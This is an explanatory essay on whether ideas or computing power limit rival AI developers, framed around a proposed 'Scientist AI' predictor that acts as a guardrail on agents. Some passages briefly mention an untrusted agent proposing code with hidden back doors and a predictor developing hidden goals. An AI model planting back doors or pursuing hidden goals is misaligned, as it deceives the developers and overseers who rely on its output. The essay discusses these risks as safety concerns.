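# Do design ideas or computing power limit rival builders of AI agents?

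## What is being asked, and how to tell which input limits a developer

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. A predictor answers people's questions with probabilities and explanations but takes no action itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a predictor called "Scientist AI", on the grounds that a system that only explains the world is safer than one that pursues goals in it. Scientist AI would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would attach a degree of uncertainty to their output.

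Scientists could use such a system to speed up research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues also want to ask it whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent, one more capable than people, that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. They would rather ask a predictor than an agent they don't trust, which could propose code with hidden back doors. In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his nonprofit, Bengio again gave the design of safe agents as an aim. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that designing an agent on the same principles is the next step after the guardrail.

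A good answer about which agent designs stay under control is likely to also teach a developer something about which designs work, and its competitors may learn it too. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a formal safety case that addresses the danger of the predictor itself developing hidden goals. That case does not cover deliberate misuse, or larger agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

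How much the answers would help a rival (any developer other than the one that asked) depends on whether the rival is short of good ideas or chips.

### What a design answer can contain

A design answer is whatever the predictor returns when someone asks how to build or train an agent, or whether a proposed design would work. The least detailed kind is only a judgment that a method will probably work. Even without instructions, it can influence what a competitor does. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that it is possible and they work hard to repeat it. Someone who learns that a method fails, or fails at large scale, need not run the experiments that would have shown it.

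Other answers contain more information. An answer might give a training recipe, which specifies what data to train a model on, in what order, and how to divide a budget between a larger model and a longer training run. It might describe a new architecture, which changes the structure of the neural network. Or it might leave the model unchanged and describe a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Bengio and colleagues describe a very simple harness in their own paper, as something to avoid. It feeds the predictor's outputs and new observations back into its next query, which turns the predictor into an agent.

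Answers of the same kind can differ enormously in value. The value of a new method is usually measured by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computing work needed to reach the same performance. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* estimates a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale for the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. For multi-query attention, a later change to one component of the transformer, it estimates a training gain of about 1×, or no gain, though the change does make the finished model cheaper to run. So "the predictor revealed an architecture" could describe almost nothing or one of the largest advances in the field.

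The predictor may also be unable to answer. When the data fit several theories, Bengio and colleagues would have the system propose an experiment to distinguish them, which people would then run. For an agent design, that experiment may well be a training run, so whoever asked would still need the compute to run it.

### Inputs and binding constraints

Building an agent takes design ideas, compute (computing work, or the chips that supply it), data and training tasks, and engineers who can make the system run. Adding more of one input does not always increase output.

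If a bakery's oven can bake 200 loaves a day, its staff can shape 300, and it has flour for 500, it can sell only 200. More flour or staff would not raise output. The oven is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output, so that adding more of the others helps little. A second oven of the same size would raise output to 300 rather than 400, because the staff would then be the limit. A new sourdough recipe would not increase output, but a recipe that halved the baking time would increase it as much as a second oven. Design answers differ in much the same way, and a developer short of compute benefits most from one that makes its compute go further.

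The term comes from economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advised governments of poor countries to look for the constraint whose removal would raise growth the most, instead of working down a long list of reforms. They warned that this may not be the most conspicuous obstacle. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks worthwhile investments rather than savings. Likewise, a conspicuous tenfold shortage of chips is a reason to suspect that compute is the main constraint, but it doesn't prove it.

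Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, add that nobody can judge an input in isolation, since it is a constraint only when it is scarce relative to the inputs used with it. They study schooling, which rose in the developing world from an average of 2 years per person in 1950 to 7 in 2010. Yet in Ghana, for example, income per head stagnated while schooling spread. One possible explanation is that the economy did not lack skills. Another is that the schools taught very little, so years of schooling overstated the supply of skills. Counts of chips or researchers can mislead in the same way.

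Prices give some evidence, because firms bid up the price of whatever they are short of. Changes in the supply of one input while the others stay the same give better evidence. A developer limited by compute should soon produce better models when it gets more chips, while one limited by ideas should mostly produce larger versions of what it already had.

### Putting a number on an answer

To compare an idea with a stock of chips, researchers use effective compute:

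E = A × C

Here C is physical compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps), and A is algorithmic efficiency, the amount a developer gets out of each operation. Epoch AI gives the same definition in an essay on software progress and notes that better training data also raises A, so A covers more than algorithms.

The bakery and the formula E = A × C are opposite extremes, since no amount of flour can replace an oven, while doubling efficiency in the formula always has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Each can be right about a different stage. The formula gives the value of a method once it works. Getting it to work takes people and experiments, and how far research labour can replace compute at that stage is a separate, disputed question.

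Now suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute. This gap is realistic, since by Epoch AI's figures Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose also that the leader and the rival start out equally efficient, each with some methods the other lacks, so the gap in effective compute is also 10×. The rival then gets a design answer that triples its effective compute.

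If the leader was already using the method, only the rival's A triples, and the gap falls from 10× to 3.3×. If the method is new to both and both adopt it, A triples for both, and the gap stays at 10×.

This result depends partly on the assumption that both developers start out equally efficient. A rival that has no special methods of its own and lacks one of the leader's 3× methods starts 30× behind, and learning that method reduces the gap to 10×. Copying alone cannot bring such a rival any closer, because the remaining 10× is the difference in physical compute. To get closer, it needs a gain that the leader does not share. The example also assumes that the method helps equally at both scales, and not every method does. If it is worth 3× with the leader's compute but only 2× with the rival's, giving it to both developers widens a 10× gap to 15×.

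*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) analyzes the shared case with a conceptual model of large, medium and small investors in compute. Rising efficiency has an access effect, in which a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 in 2021, because both hardware and algorithms improved. Rising efficiency also has a performance effect, in which every developer, including the largest, gets more from the same budget. The leaders stay ahead while other developers reach the capabilities the leaders had earlier.

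In the shared case, the rival still has three times the effective compute it had before, even though the gap is unchanged. The ratio is useful for judging who will win a race, but the risk that a careless developer will reach a dangerous level of capability at all is better judged by the rival's own total, which rises in either case.

A gain can also be expressed as time. If software progress multiplies A by g every year, then progress takes ln k / ln g years to deliver a gain of k, or

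months = 12 × ln k / ln g

| Gain from the answer (k) | Months at g = 3 | Months at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 3× | 12 | 5.7 |
| 10× | 25 | 12 |
| 50× | 43 | 20 |

The faster the field moves, the less time any one answer saves the rival, who would soon have made up the same ground anyway. Estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. A 3× answer saves 19 months if g is 2× a year and a little over 3 months if it is 50×.

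These months measure how long the rival would otherwise have waited for software progress to bring the same benefit, with its stock of chips held fixed. If it was also buying chips, it would have waited less. The benefit is also delayed, because a rival that fully understands a new training method still has to train a model with it. Epoch AI supposes this might take three months, during which the leader makes further progress.

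### Catching up and moving the frontier

A developer catches up by reaching a level that another developer has already reached, and moves the frontier by reaching one that nobody has. Developers with little compute can try to invent better methods than the leaders', copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Epoch AI points out that only invention gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders, though copying and distillation can bring them close enough to try.

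Distillation also shows a weakness in the concept of effective compute. Suppose the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train. A rival that trains on that model's outputs may get close to its performance with far less compute, which looks like a large rise in A. But Epoch AI notes that if the rival spent the full 10^25 FLOP, distillation would not make its model better than the one it learned from.

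Leaders and followers may be limited by different inputs. A follower knows that its target is attainable and can often use the leader's product, so it may have little need for ideas but a great need for chips or for people who can run a large training job. A leader with plenty of chips and skilled people may not know what to try next. The answer to a design question could then be worth more to the leader than to the follower. Learning only whether a method works would be worth almost nothing to a follower that has already seen it succeed.

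### The competing accounts

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that ideas have become scarce and that there are now "more companies than ideas". He said that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors from 2017, so proving a new idea does not take the largest computers. Patel replied that the transformer became widely accepted only as people showed that it worked with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever also granted that compute becomes one of the big differences between developers when they all work within the same paradigm.

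Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most for competing at the frontier and that greater efficiency probably can't make up for having ten times less of it, though it describes the evidence as limited. Its main reason is that the leaders can also use most sources of efficiency, so the gains cancel, as in the worked example. Design answers still have value under this view, because a developer short of compute gains from anything that raises A, just as the baker gains from the faster recipe.

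The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) reports a model in which each extra dollar of training compute buys a smaller improvement, and "meek" models, those trained with modest resources, approach the performance of the best. A tenfold difference in effective compute would then produce only a small difference in capability, and better design ideas would at most speed up a convergence already under way. But Pilz and colleagues observe that in zero-sum contests, such as algorithmic trading, a marginal lead can bring most of the reward.

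Data and training tasks may also limit a developer. Epoch AI suggests in its essay that better data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the measured progress in software. If so, past gains in A overstate what a design answer could deliver by itself, since a developer given a description of a good dataset would still need the dataset. Pilz and colleagues caution that large training runs are hard engineering and that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model. A rival short of engineers could have a correct design and the chips to train it, and still fail to get the model to work.

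## How much compute a better algorithm saves

The number of months a design answer saves a rival depends on g, the yearly rate of software progress. Epoch AI collected the published estimates of g in February 2026, and the error bars on those estimates ran from about 1.1× to 300×. Some of this spread is noise, and the rest arises because researchers count different things as software progress, including gains that only a developer with a lot of compute can get.

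### Two ways to measure software progress

Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they record the release date, training compute and performance of past models, then estimate how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen.

One way to measure the saving is to pick a score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites an early example from image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7× a year. This method needs few assumptions, but the result depends heavily on the score chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that the compute needed to classify 60% of a standard set of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while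 the compute needed for 88% halved every 20 days. Few models reach the hardest scores, so two released close together can determine the whole trend. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, compute needs would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

The alternative is to fit one equation to many models at once. Ho and colleagues did this with 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, starting from a known scaling law:

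L = E + p/N^β + q/D^γ

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that progress makes each parameter and each word of text more effective every year, at a steady exponential rate, so that a 2023 model performs like a larger 2015 model trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so multiplying the two yearly gains gives the yearly gain for compute.

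By this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the implied total efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stages (such as reinforcement learning) that turn the model into an assistant or agent. The chosen equation assumes that progress helps small and large models equally. Versions that Ho and colleagues tried with exponents that changed over time predicted held-out data almost as well, so their data could not show whether progress helps large models more.

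Estimates from newer models are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate 6× a year using their main method, but they had too few models to test whether progress depends on scale.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks and, at each level, drew a line through the models that used the least compute. The median slope was 16× a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. The slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000×. A commenter objected that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Removing them left the median at 16× and lowered the weighted average to 44×. Scher's own guess, which also takes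 other studies into account, is 20× a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, recalculated later) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) |
| Scher | Catching up, including post-training | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

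Scher's measure comes closest to what a follower experiences. At 16× to 60× a year, it would gain a factor of 3 within three to five months without help from a predictor. But some of this speed comes from distillation, which requires someone else to train a stronger model first.

The spread has not narrowed much since. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modeled whether AI research could accelerate itself. It found that learning this rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

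### What the figures count

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the usual way of inferring progress from past models. Developers decide how much to spend on a model after seeing how good their methods are, but the equation is fitted as if all developers in a given year had equally good methods. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes gains from the methods to the data and so understates progress. If good methods let developers use less data, the fit overstates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a moderate correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data could make true progress of 45% a year look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on the correlation's direction.

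Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the method fixed give an exponent γ of about 0.37, while the fit by Ho and colleagues gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has this exponent in its denominator, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the fit overstates the rate about ninefold. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine for all of the measured progress would cut it from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill cautions that the exponents may differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. I would not put much weight on the factor of nine, but the objection shows how little we can conclude from the historical data.

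*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the headline rates mix several kinds of improvement. By Byrnes's account, changes to the learning algorithm have added less than 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer. Other gains come from better data or from fitting the software to particular chips. Gains from fitting software to chips can't continue forever, because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed a rate of about 4× a year, and Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, a developer might use 60% of its chips' capacity, buy more chips, drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run, and then get back to 60% through better engineering. Counting the recovery as a 1.5× algorithmic gain, on top of the growth in chips, would count the same growth twice.

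Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, checks his account against a real case. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. A small open project called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, better data for 8×, better learning algorithms for 5× and optimizations for 2.5×. The split is a guess that multiplies to the right total. If it is roughly right, an answer about architecture and training methods would have provided only a small part of the saving.

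Millidge (2025) argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data plays the largest role. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Progress in both together came to 1.57× a year, about half the rate that Ho and colleagues found. Mertens and colleagues (2026) studied 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and likewise attribute a modest 7.5× to progress shared by all developers.

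Most of the text collections that Patel and Han used are selections from the same public crawl of the web. A rival that learned how to make those selections could repeat much of the work, so this kind of data gain is easier to pass on in an answer than a private dataset. Patel and Han warn that their comparison may undervalue model recipes, which mainly helped by making much larger training runs possible without breaking down.

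### Testing the changes one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues trained their own models, which avoids the selection problem. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older equivalent (a procedure called ablation), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most of the changes had small effects. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving normalization before each layer's main computation instead of after it. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters during training, gained 1.67× over SGD (stochastic gradient descent), an older and simpler rule. A newer way of encoding word order gained 1.44×, a newer activation function 1.17×, and changes to the learning rate schedule less than 1.05×.

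Combining improvements also saves less compute than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time and keeps a compressed memory of earlier words. The Transformer instead processes all the words of a passage together and computes how much each one bears on the others. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, gives a predicted saving of 21.7× for a modern Transformer over an LSTM at the same loss, but the measured saving was 7.9×. For four changes made to the Transformer since 2017, the predicted saving was 3.55× and the measured saving was 1.33×.

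Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern system are suited to one another. Similarly, a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than a Model T. A rival that lacks only one part of a modern recipe could therefore gain the full measured amount from learning it, but a rival that replaces its whole recipe should expect much less than the product of the listed gains. Patel and Han's results show a similar pattern. Their separate gains of 12× and 3.7× multiply to 44×, but 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years.

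### How the gain grows with compute

If small changes add up to so little, something else must explain the large historical totals. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach a given loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss (the loss above the minimum) of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The Transformer's advantage is scale-dependent, meaning it changes with the amount of compute. A Transformer without the later improvements had almost the same scaling slope as a modern one, so those improvements help about equally at every size they tested.

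A short derivation shows where this comes from. Suppose that reducible loss is aC^(−α) under the old method and a′C^(−α′) under the new one. Write f(C) for the new method's compute-equivalent gain over the old method run with compute C. The new method then needs only C/f to reach the same loss, so

aC^(−α) = a′(C/f)^(−α′)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1−α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on compute (C), so it is the same for every builder. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as the curves hold.

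Gundlach and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the gain grows as C^0.28. This agrees with the two measurements above. On the fitted curves, an LSTM needs about a hundred times more compute to reach the stricter loss than the looser one, so the formula predicts that the gain rises by a factor of 3.6. The measured gain rose from 7.9× to 29×, a factor of 3.7.

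In this formula, C is the compute that the old method would have needed. A rival's chips determine K, the compute it can spend on the new method. The gain grows as K^(α′/α−1), which is K^0.39 for these exponents. If we round the exponent to 0.4 for illustration, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute gets a gain that is 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times smaller. For example, if the leader's gain is 100×, the rival's is 40×.

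Giving both developers the method would then turn a 10× gap in effective compute into a 25× gap, measured by the compute the old method would have needed, though the gap in physical compute would still be 10×. The rival would not necessarily fall further behind in performance. If the fitted curves are extended to a leader with 10^22 FLOP and a rival with 10^21, the rival's loss is 0.22 higher than the leader's when both use LSTMs and 0.19 higher when both use Transformers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest resources catch up, likewise concludes that changing the exponent would not alter its result.

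### Rebuilding the historical total

The other large change whose benefit depends on scale was in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most extra compute on a larger model, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, using a model named Chinchilla, found that the model and its training text should grow in equal proportion. The correction made little difference to small models, which is one reason the mistake lasted. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, but only by a factor of about 2 at a tenth of that compute.

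They then combined all the changes at 2023 compute levels:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's division of compute | 352× |
| Kaplan's division to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| All other changes included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. For a developer training with 10^16 FLOP, all the changes together give a gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× that ten years of Moore's law would bring from hardware.

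The statistical method's figure of 22,000× is 6.5 times this total. Better data, better tokenizers (the software that splits text into units) and many small innovations might explain the gap. If Whitfill is right, the larger figure may itself be too high. Some commentary uses a total above 20,000× from an earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to 2025. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarizes that version.

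The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger Transformers, with nothing new invented after the first, seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. Rivals already use Transformers and know the Chinchilla result, so a predictor can't reveal either of the two biggest gains to them. An answer about a new method helps a rival only as much as that method improves on the rival's current one, at the rival's own scale.

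### How well the result holds up

The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the reconstruction extends the curves at least four orders of magnitude beyond the training runs, so small errors in the slope can change the result a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, which few people now study.

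Based on other people's papers, the reconstruction treated one later change as worth a constant 2×. This change was the mixture-of-experts design, in which each word passes through only part of the network. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies of the design's gain, one that put it at 7× with 10^22 FLOP and another that put it at 20× with 10^20. Although the studies disagree about the size of the gain, both found that it grows with compute, so either one would make scale dependence more important than the reconstruction implies.

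Some methods favor the smaller developer. Forethought also cites a finding that filtering out poor training data helps small models but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Patel and Han expect something similar, because a large model has spare capacity for low-quality text. In the formula above, such a method has the smaller exponent, and sharing it would narrow the gap in effective compute.

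Post-training is the largest omission, especially for agents. Epoch AI estimates the gain from the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering, at roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Nobody has published a curve showing how this gain changes with compute. Forethought makes a plausible argument that it probably grows, since reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and small models level off at much lower performance. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Gains that depend on scale can't easily explain this, but better data might.

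### What follows for limits on ideas and on compute

Forethought concludes that a cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of 3× algorithmic progress a year suggests, because much of that progress depended on larger runs. It estimates, using the earlier version of the reconstruction, that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the compute needed for a given loss would have halved about every 13 months rather than every 7. Even this slower progress came almost entirely from the Transformer.

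Holding back algorithms while compute keeps growing would work less well. A scale-dependent method becomes easier to find as training runs grow, because its advantage grows with them. Forethought gives the example of a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100. If so, keeping a predictor's answers secret would only briefly delay rivals with plenty of compute. A rival with less compute would learn more from the answers, because its own experiments might never have shown the advantage, but it would gain less at first. With the illustrative exponent of 0.4, a method that gave that rival a 3× gain today would give it a 7.5× gain once it had ten times the compute.

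*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of why past progress favored large training runs. Developers were adding compute every year, so they had much more reason to look for methods that would use it than for methods that work best with little compute. Academic laboratories, which have less compute, already do some of the second kind of search. A predictor could make that search much easier. If someone asked it for the best way to train an agent with few chips, the answer would immediately help a rival with little compute, and we can infer little from the historical record about how large the gain could be.

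## How design knowledge spreads between AI developers

A leaked design idea gives a rival an advantage only until the rival would have learned it some other way. Developers constantly learn from papers, shared code, new colleagues, gossip and each other's products. In the best-documented cases, competitors took between two months and two years to match a new kind of model, and they spent much of that time on things other than learning the idea behind it.

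### What each channel carries

A paper usually describes the central idea and gives evidence that it works, but it tends to leave out the failed attempts and the engineering that kept a large training run going. When OpenAI published its 2020 paper on GPT-3, then an unusually large language model, it did not release the software it had used to train the model, so other developers had to write their own.

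Shared code fills that kind of gap. Megatron-LM, training code released by the chipmaker Nvidia, became part of the software behind several models of GPT-3's size. A student who had replicated the earlier GPT-2 said that with this code and enough money, a high school student could do the same. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, shows its architecture exactly, and other developers can run, study and further train it. But the parameters don't reveal the training data, and the original developers often keep the data mixture secret.

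Staff who change employers can bring unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and why. In Sequoia Capital's interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, describes two people who worked together at OpenAI on having a model operate a computer. One left for Anthropic, the other developed OpenAI's version, and both companies eventually released such a product. McGrew says the models took many years to become good enough, so the idea had reached Anthropic long before either company could use it.

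AI workers who change firms can bring knowledge to their new employer, but not their old employer's chips. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025), a study of these moves, finds that workers raise their new employer's productivity more if they come from a firm with few layers of management and a habit of experimenting.

Conversations between researchers mostly spread hints about upcoming work. A journalist seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. Competitors can use such hints to choose what to work on, but can seldom learn from them how to build it.

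Anyone can see what a product on sale does, how fast it is and where it fails, but not how its developer trained it. They can also train their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. Developers increasingly sell finished agents rather than direct access to the model, and a finished agent reveals less about the model it runs on.

Theft could give a rival everything about a model, including its trained parameters. Ben Cottier, who studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022, found no case of anyone stealing one, though a fully successful theft might never be discovered. Accidental leaks have revealed less. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* describes a misconfigured content system at Anthropic that exposed internal documents, including details of an upcoming model. Competitors could learn from the leak that the model was coming.

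Lawsuits might show which secrets companies think are worth taking. AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protection is weak, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. The largest recent case, however, has little to do with AI methods. Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* reports that Apple accuses OpenAI, two former Apple employees and a hardware startup bought by OpenAI of taking confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices. Apple now claims that 481 secrets were stolen (Dent, 2026, *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*). OpenAI has countersued, accusing Apple of stealing trade secrets too (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*). If the allegations are true, departing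 staff can take a great deal with them, but the case wouldn't show how much a training method is worth.

### Why the news that something works is valuable

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which contains Cottier's case studies, ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up imitation, donated compute second, and shared training software third. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data to build such a model, but they had not fully grasped how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with size. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up their work by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, told him that DeepMind had already begun to build larger language models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

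News that an approach works can persuade a developer to fund it. Suppose a training project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. A manager who gives it a 10% chance expects a return of $5 million and turns it down. If a competitor then announces that the same approach works, the chance may rise to 90% and the expected return to $45 million. The team will also persist longer, because a disappointing result is now more likely to come from a bug in its code than from a bad idea.

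A predictor's one-line verdict that a design will work would change the same calculation, though it might be less convincing than a rival's product. Interest in GPT-3 surged only after people began posting demonstrations of what it could do, not when the paper came out. A verdict comes with no demonstration, so a developer would have to trust the predictor's track record.

On the other hand, a predictor could assess a design before anyone has built it, whereas news of a product reaches competitors after the leader has finished the work. A rival that learned of the predictor's verdict immediately could start at the same time as the developer that requested it. The rival could also learn which designs are predicted to fail, information that companies rarely announce.

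### How long imitation has taken

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Within seven months, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. Developers and researchers outside the leading companies waited 23 months to obtain a model as good as GPT-3. The first was OPT-175B, which Meta built to replicate GPT-3 and released to approved researchers.

According to Rethink Priorities, compute was the main obstacle for most of those who tried to replicate GPT-3, followed by engineering expertise. Training data was cheap by comparison, and most of the necessary ideas were public. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, failed to replicate the model because the cloud company that gave it free use of chips could not supply enough of them. Knowing more about the design would have helped EleutherAI little, whereas Google and DeepMind had plenty of chips but lacked a design idea.

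Companies slowed this process by delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. He thinks both delays probably slowed imitation significantly, but did not estimate by how much. He guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries within about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months.

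An outline of a competitor's design can be enough to build a similar, though less accurate, system. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system similar to DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months. The team knew that AlphaFold 2 used a single network to turn aligned protein sequences into a structure, and knew its main kinds of component. DeepMind published the exact architecture and training methods only on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely its predictions matched real protein shapes, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Part of that difference may come from compute, since RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much.

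The fastest imitation followed OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. McGrew says OpenAI began developing the idea in 2021. The company released o1 in September 2024 without publishing the method. According to Schiestle and Imbrie's *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (2025), the first to follow were DeepSeek, which announced its R1 model that November; Alibaba, which released a reasoning model a week later; and Google, which announced one in December.

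| Original | Follower | Lag | What the follower had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | A detailed paper |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | The paper and shared training code |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold (academic team) | Within 7 months, less accurate | An outline of the design |
| o1 | R1 (DeepSeek), announced | 2 months | The product and a general description |
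| o1 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 2 months | The same |
| o1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 3 months | The same |

o1's followers had less information than GPT-3's and still caught up sooner. One reason is that much of the idea was already public. People had known for years that a language model does better when a prompt asks it to reason step by step, and OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to make this a habit. It also announced that performance rose as the model took longer to think.

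The other reason is probably compute. Matching GPT-3 meant training a very large model from scratch, while a developer could match o1 by adding a stage of training to a model it already had, as DeepSeek did. McGrew says that at OpenAI, too, a substantially larger pre-training run may have to wait years for a new data center, whereas the company got from the first o1 model to its much stronger successor, o3, in about six months. So ideas spread fastest when they take little compute to use.

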